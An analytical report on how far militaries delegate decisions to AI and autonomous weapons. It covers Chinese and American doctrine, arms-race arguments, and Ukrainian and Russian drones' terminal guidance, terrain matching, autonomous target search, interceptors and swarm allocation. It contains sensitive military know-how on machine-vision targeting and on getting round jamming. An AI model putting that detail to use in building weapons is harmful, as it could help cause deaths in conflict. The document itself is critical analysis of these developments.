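Speed is only one motive for delegation. In the 2015 speech, Work hypothesized that authoritarian governments, which see people as the weak link, would "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions". Work's evidence was the Soviet plan for a reconnaissance-strike complex, a network of sensors and long-range weapons that was to run entirely automatically. According to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*, Work also thought that independent weapons might attract authoritarian leaders by concentrating the power to act in a few hands. Work said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority to machines only for things that happen faster than humans can react, such as cyber and electronic warfare.

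In the delegation game, a ruler who distrusts officers sees a lower *c*, because relying on people carries its own risks. This motive might be stronger at higher ranks, since a general with a corps is more dangerous to a dictator than a drone pilot is. But a dictator may be just as unwilling to share power with a machine.

Kania (2017) surveyed Chinese-language sources for *Battlefield Singularity* and found that some strategists in the People's Liberation Army expected human minds to become unable to keep up with combat. Commanders would then move from in the loop to on the loop. These strategists were interested in AI for command as well as weapons. AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol had impressed them because they compared a Go player to a commander planning a battle. China's Joint Staff Department called for AI in operational command and planning.

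Go has fixed rules and a board that both players can see, so AlphaGo's victory was weak evidence about war. Kania also found no settled Chinese doctrine on the subject. Senior PLA officers tend to keep decisions for themselves and sometimes bypass their subordinates to direct individual units. Kania thought this habit might lead them to prefer AI to the judgment of people they distrusted, or make them reluctant to delegate to AI at all. The Communist Party's insistence on controlling the army could be another obstacle to delegation.

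Later evidence shows China's ambition to use military AI more clearly than any delegation of decisions to it. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in its *How AI is changing warfare* (2024) that no Chinese weapon then appeared to have meaningful autonomy from AI. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) describes the integration of AI as increasingly central to a programme that Xi Jinping treats as a top priority. Such a programme can add a lot of software to headquarters while leaving every decision with a general. Work's hypothesis about authoritarian armies is still plausible, but evidence from China has not yet confirmed it.

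### Hyperwar

John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, a technology entrepreneur, proposed the boldest American version of the idea. According to the American Security Project's *Hyperwar*, they defined hyperwar in 2017 as conflict in which human decisions are almost entirely absent from Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. In a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, they wrote that hyperwar's speed would come almost equally from AI analysis of intelligence and AI support for command decisions, and that autonomous weapons alone did not define it. Husain was the chief executive of SparkCognition, an AI company, and Allen sat on its board, so both had a commercial interest in the forecast.

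Their emphasis on intelligence and command agrees with the bottleneck calculation, in which faster weapons save very little time. But their definition treats the decision cycle as a single thing. A gun that defends a ship completes the cycle in seconds, while a theatre command may need weeks to learn whether its attacks on fuel are working. Software can speed up the command's decisions, but the command can't observe the full effect of its attacks before the enemy's tanks start to run out of fuel. Almost instant responses are therefore credible for the gun but hard to imagine for a campaign. The 2018 article also left open where a human would fit into the process, while the original definition was more definite about the role of people.

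### Is this an arms race?

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre (2021) denies that military competition in AI is an arms race, but accepts that it could speed up war, weaken human control and tempt countries to cut corners on testing. He told Rodriguez that AI makes up only about 1 percent of the US defence budget, and that the real contest is over which military can adopt the technology successfully.

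The budget figure is a fair objection to talk of a spending race, but it is weak evidence about delegation. Dropping an approval step can cost almost nothing, so two armies could end up in the prisoner's dilemma while spending very little. An army could also spend heavily on AI and delegate nothing.

Scharre's more important point, made in Foreign Affairs (2019), is that the real danger for each country is the perception of a race, which could prompt everyone to rush unsafe systems into use. The delegation game supports this, because armies act on their estimates of *a* and *c*. Two armies that both overestimate the advantage will delegate and suffer the accidents, even if they would not have done so had they known the true values. Scharre has since told TIME that a lack of national or international coordination could still lead to a dangerous arms race.

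### What war does to the willingness to delegate

Kempkey and colleagues argue that war makes threats feel greater and speed more valuable, so leaders may give AI systems wider access to information, the power to issue commands and the freedom to act without approval. A system that could issue commands and act without approval over several days of operations would be on rung 4.

They call this the most speculative part of their work and do not estimate its probability. It assumes that war increases the sense of threat and that a greater sense of threat leads to wider powers for AI, and they say both links still need testing. They also make the opposite case, that because failure in war can be devastating, leaders may become more cautious and prefer slower, reliable systems to unpredictable new ones. War may therefore raise both *a* and *c*.

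States may be more willing to automate higher-level decisions when they are losing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, despite assurances from several governments that people will keep control. A government that expects defeat has less to lose from accidents. The same reasoning applies to a campaign, where a headquarters that is being overrun might accept planning software it would have rejected a month earlier.

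Such a choice might outlast the emergency. Kempkey and colleagues warn that early decisions to deploy AI are often hard to reverse, because armies build other systems around it. By the time the front stabilizes, the headquarters may no longer have the officers who used to do its planning.

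## What decisions has jamming moved on to attack drones in Ukraine?

The small attack drones used in the war in Ukraine began as remote-controlled aircraft. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone navigates, finds the target and flies the drone into it, all over a radio link. Electronic warfare can drown out that link, and can block or falsify the satellite signals that longer-range drones use to work out their position. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, engineers on both sides have responded by moving the pilot's jobs on to the drone, one at a time.

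Which job has to move depends on where the signal fails. The last column gives the rung on the ladder of delegated decisions.

| What fails | What the drone must do by itself | What a person still chooses | Rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio link, shortly before impact | Steer to the target | The particular target | 1 |
| Satellite navigation, on the way | Find its position from pictures of the ground | The target and the route | 1 |
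| Radio link, before the target comes into view | Find and pick a target | The area and the kind of target | 2 |

### The last few hundred metres

A drone often loses its link to the pilot just before impact, when it drops behind trees or buildings and nears the jammer protecting the target. Terminal guidance lets the drone keep steering towards the target without that link. The pilot marks the target on the screen, and a small onboard computer stores its appearance. The computer then searches each new video frame for the same pattern, measures its distance from the centre of the picture and steers to reduce that distance.

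NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of one such drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot selected an old car moving along a dirt road, saw a red flash that confirmed the lock and let go of the control stick. The drone then flew itself to the car. Its computer steers for the last 500 metres, which would take 20 seconds at an illustrative speed of 25 metres per second. If jamming has cut the link, the pilot cannot call off the attack during those seconds, even if a civilian walks into view.

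CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in early 2025, reports that autonomous navigation, including the final approach, raised the strike success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Units often needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. But CSIS adds that Ukrainian forces expected a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point. The paper is based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, and some of the people interviewed sell the equipment.

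If those rates are right, the add-on computer is cheap for what it does. Raising the hit rate from 15 to 75 percent cuts the average number of drones used per hit from 6.7 to 1.3. The module therefore saves money if it costs less than four times as much as the drone, or less than $2,000 for an illustrative $500 drone. If the module only raised the hit rate from 20 to 30 percent, the limit would fall to $250. A Raspberry Pi 4, a hobbyist single-board computer, or a Chinese equivalent costs about $100, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, though a complete module also needs software and often a better camera.

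The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) cites a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years and still called it "raw" in May 2025. Terminal guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones. Crews struggled to bring quadcopters close enough to use it, the software had trouble following moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away. CSIS, by contrast, had put the average recognition range in combat at 1 kilometre.

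Much of the difficulty is that a distant target fills few pixels. Suppose a camera's picture is 640 pixels wide and covers a 90-degree view. At 500 metres the picture spans 1,000 metres of ground, so a seven-metre tank fills only four or five pixels and can look much like a bush. At 100 metres the tank fills about 22. A narrower lens puts more pixels on the tank but shows less of its surroundings, and good thermal cameras are expensive. A drone can also lose its target after locking on. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle, then veered away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

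In 2024, according to CSIS, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about one for every 200 of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds that Ukraine built that year. By October 2026 dozens of Ukrainian units were using the Lupynis module, but the number of units doesn't show what share of drones have such modules, because some units may fly far more drones than others.

### A cable instead of a computer

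Fibre-optic control defeats radio jamming without any of this software. The drone unreels a thin glass cable as it flies, and video and commands travel through it. The pilot makes every decision until impact, including whether to abort, so a fibre-optic drone is not on the ladder.

Both armies turned to drones controlled through fiber-optic cable when machine vision fell short of their expectations. The Institute for the Study of War found that Russian forces gained an advantage with these drones from mid-2024 because the drones were simple, precise and easy to mass-produce. In June 2025 Ukraine was still racing to match Russian production. This is good evidence for the skeptics, since two armies under intense jamming invested heavily in a solution that delegated no decisions to the drone.

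However, cable adds weight and can snag or break. Each drone on a cable also needs its own pilot, which is a problem for an army short of people. Cable is no use to a drone that has to fly hundreds of kilometres, so onboard software has its clearest advantage at long range.

### Finding the way without satellites

A drone without satellite navigation can estimate its position from its speed, heading and flight time, but the errors build up. An error of 2 percent over 100 kilometres leaves it 2 kilometres from where it should be, too far away to see a particular fuel tank.

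Terrain matching corrects the drift. Before launch, the crew loads pictures of the ground, each tied to map coordinates. In flight, the computer compares the view from a downward camera with the stored pictures and takes the best match as its position. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a study of Russian long-range weapons by Molfar Intelligence Institute and the technology outlet AIN, notes that the American Tomahawk cruise missile used this method in the 1980s. In Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile, the control unit that processes these pictures weighs about 20 kilograms, and its processor runs at about 25 megahertz. A Raspberry Pi 4, a computer the size of a credit card, runs at 1.5 gigahertz or more.

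Russia's Susanin module contains such a system. According to Molfar Intelligence Institute, Russia fits it to the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, and to the Geran-4 and Geran-5, long-range attack drones in the family that began with the Iranian Shahed.

For terrain matching to work, the pictures must still resemble the ground. Experts interviewed in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, published by spring 2026, said that snow could confuse a system that had not been trained on it. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes terrain-matching drones for Ukraine, said the matching was only one piece and that some 35 others also had to work.

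Terrain matching automates navigation, but a person still picks the target. A drone can fly 1,000 kilometres with no human contact and still be on rung 1 if a planner chose the building it hits.

### Searching for a target

Terminal guidance does not help if the link fails before the pilot has seen a target to lock on to. In the summer of 2024 the head of a Ukrainian drone company complained that Russia placed jammers along the front line rather than near the targets, so crews had trouble keeping contact from launch on. A drone that loses its link this early can fly home, crash, attack preset coordinates or look for a target by itself.

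The drone searches using a program trained on labelled footage of vehicles and other targets. The program draws a box around each candidate, identifies its type and gives it a score. If the score passes a threshold that people set beforehand, the drone locks on and attacks, much as it would if a pilot had chosen the target. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that the models can run on cheap chips and be retrained quickly. Searching takes more computing power than locking on, and Molfar Intelligence Institute associates it with Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a civilian module that costs several hundred dollars.

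Searching for a target is also much more prone to error than following one that a person has marked. Suppose a drone flies over 500 vehicle-sized shapes, of which 5 are enemy trucks and the rest are wrecks, sheds, tractors and bushes. If the program recognises 80 percent of the trucks and mistakes 2 percent of the other shapes for trucks, it will flag 4 trucks and about 10 other things. A drone that attacks the first thing it flags will be wrong about 70 percent of the time. A higher threshold for flagging a shape would reduce these mistakes, but more drones would run out of battery without attacking anything.

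The enemy can make targets harder to identify by shape. After Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, Russian crews painted their aircraft differently and put tyres on them so that they would no longer match the stored images. A decoy that looks enough like a tank from above can also fool a program that relies on appearance. CSIS reports that AI software can detect some decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but only if engineers keep supplying new footage.

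A Ukrainian drone officer described trials at the front to Euromaidan Press in which drones with AI often missed things a human would have seen, even a tank in an open field. Merlin Hipp of the German company Lancelot Systems said his firm's model could identify Russian vehicles with over 80 percent certainty. Such a score measures the model's confidence, which may differ from how often it is right.

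Molfar argues in its study that even a 25 percent error rate hardly matters if the drones are cheap and numerous. This may be true if only wasted drones are counted, but it leaves out the people hit by mistake.

### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

The most specific claim that Ukraine has used autonomous target search to kill people concerns a single test in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker and technology supplier, told New Scientist in June 2026 that a Ukrainian unit had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to the Ukrainian news site glavnoe.in.ua, they flew three to five kilometres to a designated area and then began searching for and attacking targets.

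Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) calls the interview the most compelling evidence yet that AI alone has decided to kill people. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, the drones were on rung 2 with a human out of the loop, since nobody could watch or stop them. But the evidence for the deaths is thin, because the drones sent back no video. Crews later flew ordinary drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck". On a heavily contested part of the front, artillery or another drone could have done the same damage before the ordinary drones arrived.

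Kokhanovskyy was not present at the test. He also has a stake in the issue, because he thinks Ukraine should relax its rules and is building an autonomous battery of interceptor drones. But he said that Ukraine never used the method more widely, which someone selling such systems would be unlikely to invent.

Kyiv has not confirmed the test. Its official position, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), is that Ukraine fields no systems able to select and engage targets without human involvement. Another Small Wars Journal article reports that Ukrainian rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack, and that the military says it follows international humanitarian law. However, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing AI that selects targets independently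 in Russian-occupied Crimea. An army can test a weapon in combat, and attack people with it, without officially fielding it.

### Russian drones without antennas

By May 2025, Russia was testing drones that search for their own targets. That month a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert observed a group of six Russian drones whose wings were painted different colours so that they could recognise one another. The Institute for the Study of War's description does not name the model but fits the V2U, a Russian attack drone with a range of up to 80 kilometres and a three-kilogram warhead. The V2U carried a Jetson module, a high-resolution camera and a laser rangefinder. It reportedly navigated by the terrain, picked its own target and needed no operator to authorise the strike. The parts are physical evidence of what the drone could do, but the claim that it attacked without approval is harder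 to verify.

On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, the drone flew in a group of about six that sent no radio signals. Molniyas recovered in the city had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Their Jetson computers were unencrypted, and Ukrainian experts said one contained terrain images and code showing which kinds of target it had been trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers were its products.

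A missing antenna rules out a remote pilot but does not prove that the drone chose its own target, because terrain matching alone could have guided it to a fixed point. The code is stronger evidence that it chose, but it comes from Ukrainian officials. The New York Times article also did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

Even by the Ukrainian account, the operators made most of the targeting decision. They sent the drone to a specific petrol station, and it was supposed to find the propane tanks on its final approach. This is rung 2 in an area the size of a forecourt. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get round a nearby building. The civilians seem to have died because the drone steered badly, regardless of what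 it had recognised. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case in which a Russian drone with an autonomous system killed civilians.

### The strikes on Kyiv in December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Russian drones struck Kyiv throughout the day, killing at least nine people, injuring 49 and damaging the German embassy. The next day a jet-powered drone hit the roof of a shopping centre and killed at least four more. The deaths and damage are well documented, but it is less certain how the drones found the places they hit.

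The main account comes from Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology. In a post quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, he wrote that one electronic "dome" over Kyiv stops Shaheds from using satellite navigation and a second blocks radio control. He wrote that Russia was therefore shelling the city practically "at random" with drones that guide themselves. According to Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, jamming can knock such a drone off its target but can't shoot it down or redirect it, and Ukraine imports all the missiles that work well against it.

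Beskrestnov also described to the Financial Times two programs for a drone that jamming has disrupted, according to the Ukrainian article *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*. Under the standard program, the drone keeps looking for a target until it runs out of fuel. Under the other, it strikes anywhere. The first program is on rung 2, but fuel is the only real limit on the search. A drone under the second does not choose a target. In both cases, a person decided beforehand what the drone should do when its guidance failed, and accepted that it might do this over a city.

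The two programs could look alike from the ground, since either might send a drone into a car park. A simple navigation error might do the same. To tell them apart, investigators would need the software from the drones that hit Kyiv, just as they had the software from the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia.

Kryzhanivska cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counts roughly 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours. Luzghin thinks Russia is using the city as a test range, to calibrate optical guidance and to learn from residents' videos what the drones hit. This is plausible because daylight helps cameras, but he infers the motive from the pattern of attacks, which would look the same if Russia wanted to frighten people during the working day.

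### How many drones choose their own targets?

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither side had used AI drones at scale, but it also reported that Russia was launching 30 to 50 drones resembling the V2U every day, a rate of at least 900 a month. The two findings are compatible because both sides use so many drones; Ukraine alone built about 5,500 a day in 2024.

The conclusion still holds for target search but is out of date for terminal guidance. Meduza reported that by August 2026 machine vision was in use at scale to lock on to targets after an operator had chosen them. On target search, drone developers interviewed by spring 2026 said that both sides had the separate parts of a fully autonomous weapon but were not widely using complete ones. Later reports describe more frequent use but do not show that it has become routine. Luzghin's count for Kyiv averages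 slightly over 30 drones a day, close to the lower figure for the Russian trials of May 2025, and the drones counted may not all have searched for targets.

Some reports are hard to classify. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that they use Bumblebee drones from Swift Beat, a company owned by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), the software recognises a target, locks on and steers to impact, and the drone can work with or without a pilot. The same drone could be on rung 1 in one attack, if a soldier marks the target before the link fails, and on rung 2 in the next, if it recognises and attacks a truck that no person has seen.

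### Who chooses targets for deep strikes?

Drones that fly far beyond the front line have so far mostly had less authority than a V2U searching for targets near the front, even though they spend the most time without human contact. A planner has to choose the refinery or air base before launch, because the crew must load a route and pictures of the ground along it. The drone may then pick out a storage tank or an aircraft when it arrives.

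This is partly a technical limit. Without a satellite network or a chain of radio relays, a long-range drone can attack only fixed objects whose coordinates planners already know. Molfar's study argues that Russia wants autonomous search because it would remove this limit and let drones hunt moving targets deep in Ukraine. In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding a Jetson Orin chip in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. The chip would give the missile enough computing power to search for targets, but its presence does not show what operators allow the missile to attack.

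Ukraine has similar ambitions. In May 2025 Fedorov, then minister for digital transformation, announced a "mother drone" that carries two FPV drones up to 300 kilometres. He said it could find and strike aircraft, air defences and infrastructure by itself. The Institute for the Study of War said its effectiveness and autonomy were unclear because it was still in battlefield testing. If it works as Fedorov described, it would extend rung 2 from a few kilometres beyond the front to a large part of the enemy's rear.

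Software also influences the choice of target before launch. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield data system, includes a program called Avengers that finds possible targets in drone video so that staff can pass them to strike units. Avengers, like Maven, has no authority to order an attack. None of the onboard functions that jamming has encouraged would decide whether to attack refineries before railways, which is a rung 4 decision.

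## Who decides when interceptor drones and swarms fight at speed?

Jamming shifts decisions to a drone because the pilot can no longer reach it. Speed could have the same effect even if every radio link worked, because a person may need longer to decide than the fight allows. Ukraine's air defence is a good test of this. Its crews fight Russia's long-range Shahed drones partly with interceptor drones, small fast aircraft that chase a target and ram it. Russia has begun to fit jammers to some Shaheds, but the defenders' main complaint is lack of time.

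A typical interceptor such as the Sting, made by the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets, costs around $2,300, according to Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026). DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026) credits interceptors with 70 percent of the 1,704 Shaheds Ukraine destroyed in January 2026. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (2026) reports that interceptors destroyed more than 33,000 Russian drones of all types in March, or over a thousand a day. The cheaper Sting was then the leading interceptor, ahead of costlier semi-autonomous rivals. The large number of targets had not by itself forced Ukraine to remove pilots from interception.

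### From radar track to kill

A radar measures an object's position repeatedly, and software combines the measurements into a track of the object's direction and speed. In a typical interception, as the news agency RBC-Ukraine described it in August 2026, the crew learns the target's approximate area, height, speed and direction and sends an interceptor there. The pilot then searches the sky through the drone's camera, closes in and attacks. AI mostly helps by recognising the target and locking on to it.

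In June 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, announced a system for automating drone interceptions from a company in Brave1, the government's accelerator for military technology. The Ministry of Defence's *Next-generation interceptors* says that the system automates 95 percent of an interception, from launch to the destruction of the Shahed. The operator watches the tracks, selects one and orders the attack. The system flies the interceptor to the target, recognises it and steers into it. Ukrainian forces tested the system successfully in combat in the Kharkiv region.

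A month later the Ukrainian company F-Drones demonstrated an interceptor called LITAVR that divides the work differently. According to RBC-Ukraine, it needs only radar coordinates to take off, catch up with the target and lock on. It then slows down a few hundred metres away and follows the target until a person orders the kill.

| Step | Usual practice | System tested in the Kharkiv region | LITAVR demonstration |
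|---|---|---|---|
| Start the attack | Person | Person selects a track and clicks | Person presses "Start" |
| Fly to the target | Pilot | Software | Software |
| Find it on camera | Pilot, by eye | Software | Software |
| Give final permission | Pilot | No separate step | Person presses "Intercept" |
| Steer to impact | Pilot, sometimes with automatic lock | Software | Software |

Claims about new interceptors call for some caution. F-Drones had not yet tried the automated LITAVR system in combat, and the ministry gave no success rate for the Kharkiv system in its announcement. A manager at Dignitas, a Ukrainian charity that trains interceptor crews, told LB.ua that some manufacturers had asked for help testing interceptors that turned out not to fly properly.

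### What one click is worth

The 95 percent figure measures the machine's share of the work. It is a poor measure of authority, because the remaining 5 percent includes the choice of target. The Kharkiv system is therefore on rung 1 of the ladder, as is an attack drone that steers itself to a car its pilot has marked. However, when the interceptor arrives, its software has to identify which object in view is the one on the radar track. If two drones are flying close together, the software chooses between them, which is rung 2, though only within a very small area.

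The operator judges with one click that the track is an enemy drone and that it warrants an interceptor, but bases this on a symbol, before the interceptor's camera has seen anything. LITAVR's "Intercept" button allows a better-informed decision, because the operator presses it when the interceptor is already close to the target and could notice that the supposed Shahed is a friendly aircraft.

Neither Fedorov nor the ministry said how long the click takes. Suppose an interception lasts five minutes and the operator's 5 percent is a share of that time, or 15 seconds. A pilot who flies every interception by hand could then manage 12 an hour, while an operator who only selects targets could manage 240. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* gives no figures, but it also says that a pilot's workload limits how many drones one person can stop in a mass attack, and that automatic guidance would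 let one operator run several interceptions at once.

An operator who worked at that rate would spend an hour sorting symbols, giving each less than the 20 seconds that Israeli reviewers reportedly gave each of Lavender's human targets. Automating the flight would have made choosing the target the slow step. In Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026), Fedorov presents autonomy as a way to respond faster to mass attacks, and a defender who wants still more speed will next consider automating the click too.

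### Six seconds or four minutes

Russia's propeller-driven Geran-2 flies at up to 185 km/h. The jet-powered Geran-4 can reach 500 km/h, and the Geran-5, also jet-powered, can reach 600 km/h. At 550 km/h, a drone covers about 9 kilometres a minute, or a little over 900 metres in six seconds. Ukraine's air defences recorded about 180 jet drones in all of 2025, but Russia launched some 1,500 in July 2026 and more than 2,500 in August.

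These drones can leave Ukraine's mobile fire groups as little as six seconds to react, down from about a minute, according to *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026). Mobile fire groups are crews with truck-mounted guns who shoot at whatever passes near them. Speed can explain only part of the drop, because a drone flying at 550 km/h is three times as fast as a Geran-2, which would shorten a minute to 20 seconds.

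Low flight probably accounts for much of the rest, because ground radars struggle to locate a drone below their horizon. In Kyiv Independent's *How Russia's Shahed drones are getting more deadly* (2025), the commander of a fire group near Kyiv already spoke of having "five or six seconds" at lower altitudes. The crew, who still fired the gun themselves, had to find the drone, aim and destroy it in that time.

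The operator who launches an interceptor normally has more time, because radars elsewhere detect the drone first. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* gives detection ranges from 10–35 kilometres for one type of ground radar to 300–400 kilometres for a radar aircraft supplied by Sweden. A drone flying at 550 km/h covers 35 kilometres in nearly four minutes, but 10 kilometres in only 65 seconds. Ukraine's radar coverage is far from complete, and cities near the border get the least warning. At that speed, a drone could reach Kharkiv, about 40 kilometres from Russia, in under four and a half minutes after crossing the border. Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026) explains that jet drones can fly fast for most of such a short route, but have to slow down on longer ones to save fuel.

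Suppose a radar detects a jet drone 35 kilometres away, flying straight at it at 550 km/h, and an interceptor based at the radar can fly at 350 km/h. Ignoring the time it takes to climb, an interceptor launched immediately meets the drone 13.6 kilometres out. If the operator takes a minute to decide, they meet 10 kilometres out. Each second of delay brings the interception about 60 metres closer to the radar. That loss of distance matters, but a person still has time to look at the track and even ask a colleague about it.

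The last moments leave no such room. In that head-on approach, interceptor and target close at 900 km/h, or 250 metres a second. If the interceptor's camera picks out the target at 500 metres, a pilot has two seconds to steer, enough for at most one correction. A chase from behind is easier to steer because the gap closes slowly, but the interceptor must be faster than its target. Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s drone hunters can’t keep up with Russia’s fastest drones* gives a rule of thumb of at least 25 percent faster, or nearly 690 km/h against a drone flying at 550 km/h. The fastest interceptors that Fedorov announced in August 2026 reach 600 km/h.

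A small speed advantage is of little use. An interceptor flying at 310 km/h gains only 10 km/h on a Shahed flying at 300 km/h. If it starts 2 kilometres behind, it needs 12 minutes to catch up, and by then the Shahed has flown 60 kilometres.

Faster targets therefore make it harder to keep the better of LITAVR's two clicks, "Intercept". The drone has to follow its target while it waits for permission, and its declared top speed is 350 km/h, according to Odessa Journal, so it cannot follow a jet flying at 550 km/h. If it met the jet head-on, it would cover the last 300 metres in little more than a second. The operator would have to press "Intercept" much earlier, before there was anything useful to see, or the designers would have to drop the button. This is good evidence that tempo removes people from some decisions, starting with the late check on an attack, while a person can keep choosing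 the target for longer.

Some jet drones cruise well below their top speed. CSIS's *Drone Saturation* puts the older Geran-3's top speed at 550–600 km/h, but Ukraine's Arms Monitor reports that Ukrainian forces have recorded it cruising at about 300–350 km/h and speeding up only on the final stretch or near known air defences. A crew that detects one early may still have time to check the target again.

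### Buying time without giving up the decision

Colonel Oleksandr Saienko, a former Ukrainian brigade commander, told Euromaidan Press that operators will have less and less time "until automation becomes a requirement". Saienko thinks the difficulty has moved from hitting the drone to detecting it, identifying it and assigning a weapon to it quickly enough. The state news agency Ukrinform similarly argued in September 2026 that even with plenty of interceptors that could catch jets, defenders would have too little time to make decisions in a mass raid.

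Most of what Ukraine has done so far makes interceptors faster or reduces the number of people needed to operate them. It gave 12 technologies grants of up to €150,000 each for interceptors that reach at least 450 km/h, and its first jet-powered interceptor, the Alexa Spatium, entered service on 21 August. Wild Hornets is adding autonomy to its Sting 2.0 in steps, with automatic detection first and target guidance later, according to Unmanned Airspace (2026). 24 Kanal reported that in September Kyrylo Budanov, who led Ukraine's military intelligence in 2025, expected mass use of new interceptors to begin within months. Units were by then testing prototypes in combat.

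Remote control is another way to add people, since pilots in quiet regions can help when a city such as Kharkiv is attacked. Fedorov said in Ukrinform's *Ukraine launches new level of air defense* that interceptors had destroyed targets hundreds and thousands of kilometres from their operators. This weakens the claim that mass attacks leave no alternative to delegating decisions to machines, although adding pilots does not help in the last two seconds before impact.

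How long an operator has to decide depends partly on how close together the attacking drones arrive. Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's head of electronic and cyber warfare, said in *Still significant limits on UAV swarms* (Rozouvan, 2026) that Russia tries to launch hundreds of drones at once, but that they do not arrive together after flying 200 kilometres, which gives defenders time to react. If thirty drones reach a city over half an hour, one operator has a minute for each, but would have only two seconds for each if software on the drones timed them to arrive within the same minute.

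### Targets with nobody on board

Governments have good reasons to let a machine attack a Shahed before they let it attack a truck. A Shahed has no crew, so a correct interception kills nobody in the air. A radar track heading for a city at 500 km/h has few innocent explanations, whereas a shape beside a road may be a tractor. Sending an interceptor after a flock of birds wastes about $2,300, which is less harmful than letting through a Shahed with a 40 to 50 kilogram warhead. In the delegation game, the advantage *a* is large for Shahed interception and the harm from accidents *c* is small, so an army might delegate even if its enemy never did.

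But *c* isn't zero, because debris can hit people below and crewed aircraft share the airspace. President Zelensky said in late August that combat aircraft were now the main protection against jet drones, so a network that attacked by itself would have to distinguish those aircraft from its targets. Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. Speed doesn't reliably distinguish slower drones from crewed aircraft, because a propeller-driven Shahed flies roughly as fast as a helicopter.

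Permission to select targets automatically can also be extended from one kind of target to another. Kyiv Independent reports that the Alexa Spatium can attack helicopters and ground targets as well as drones. Nothing suggests that Ukraine lets it choose helicopters or ground targets by itself. But once an army has tested automatic target selection against Shaheds and come to trust it, extending it to crewed aircraft may take only a change of settings on interceptors already in service.

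### Several drones under one operator

Swarm software addresses a shortage of pilots more than a need for faster decisions. Human pilots struggle to operate more than five drones at once, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. Swarmer, which supplies Ukrainian units, sells software that lets one person direct a group of drones.

Alex Fink, Swarmer's president, described two kinds of missions to the financial news site MarketBeat. In some earlier missions, the software flew the drones to the target area and back, and a pilot handled the attack. In later missions, a reconnaissance drone searched, operators marked targets on its video, and the software chose which attack drone should hit each target, looking for the one with the best chance of a hit. "That was not a decision for the operator to make," Fink said. The drones can also coordinate which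 one strikes first and adapt if one fails.

A small example shows why people might want to hand this matching over to a computer. Drone A has an 80 percent chance of hitting truck 1 and a 70 percent chance of hitting truck 2. Drone B's chances are 70 percent and 20 percent. If A takes truck 1, its best target, B is left with truck 2, and the expected number of hits is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0. Swapping targets raises it to 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. There are more than 3.6 million ways to pair ten drones with ten targets. A computer can find the best pairing almost at once, and an operator can't improve on it if the estimated chances are right.

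This is rung 3 without rung 2, since software allocates the targets but people have picked every one. Having people pick the targets also avoids a known weakness of AI targeting. A Ukrainian drone commander said in 2025 that it got confused by trees and mistook the shine of puddles for vehicles. If the same software had both searched for targets and allocated them, it could have sent drones to attack puddles.

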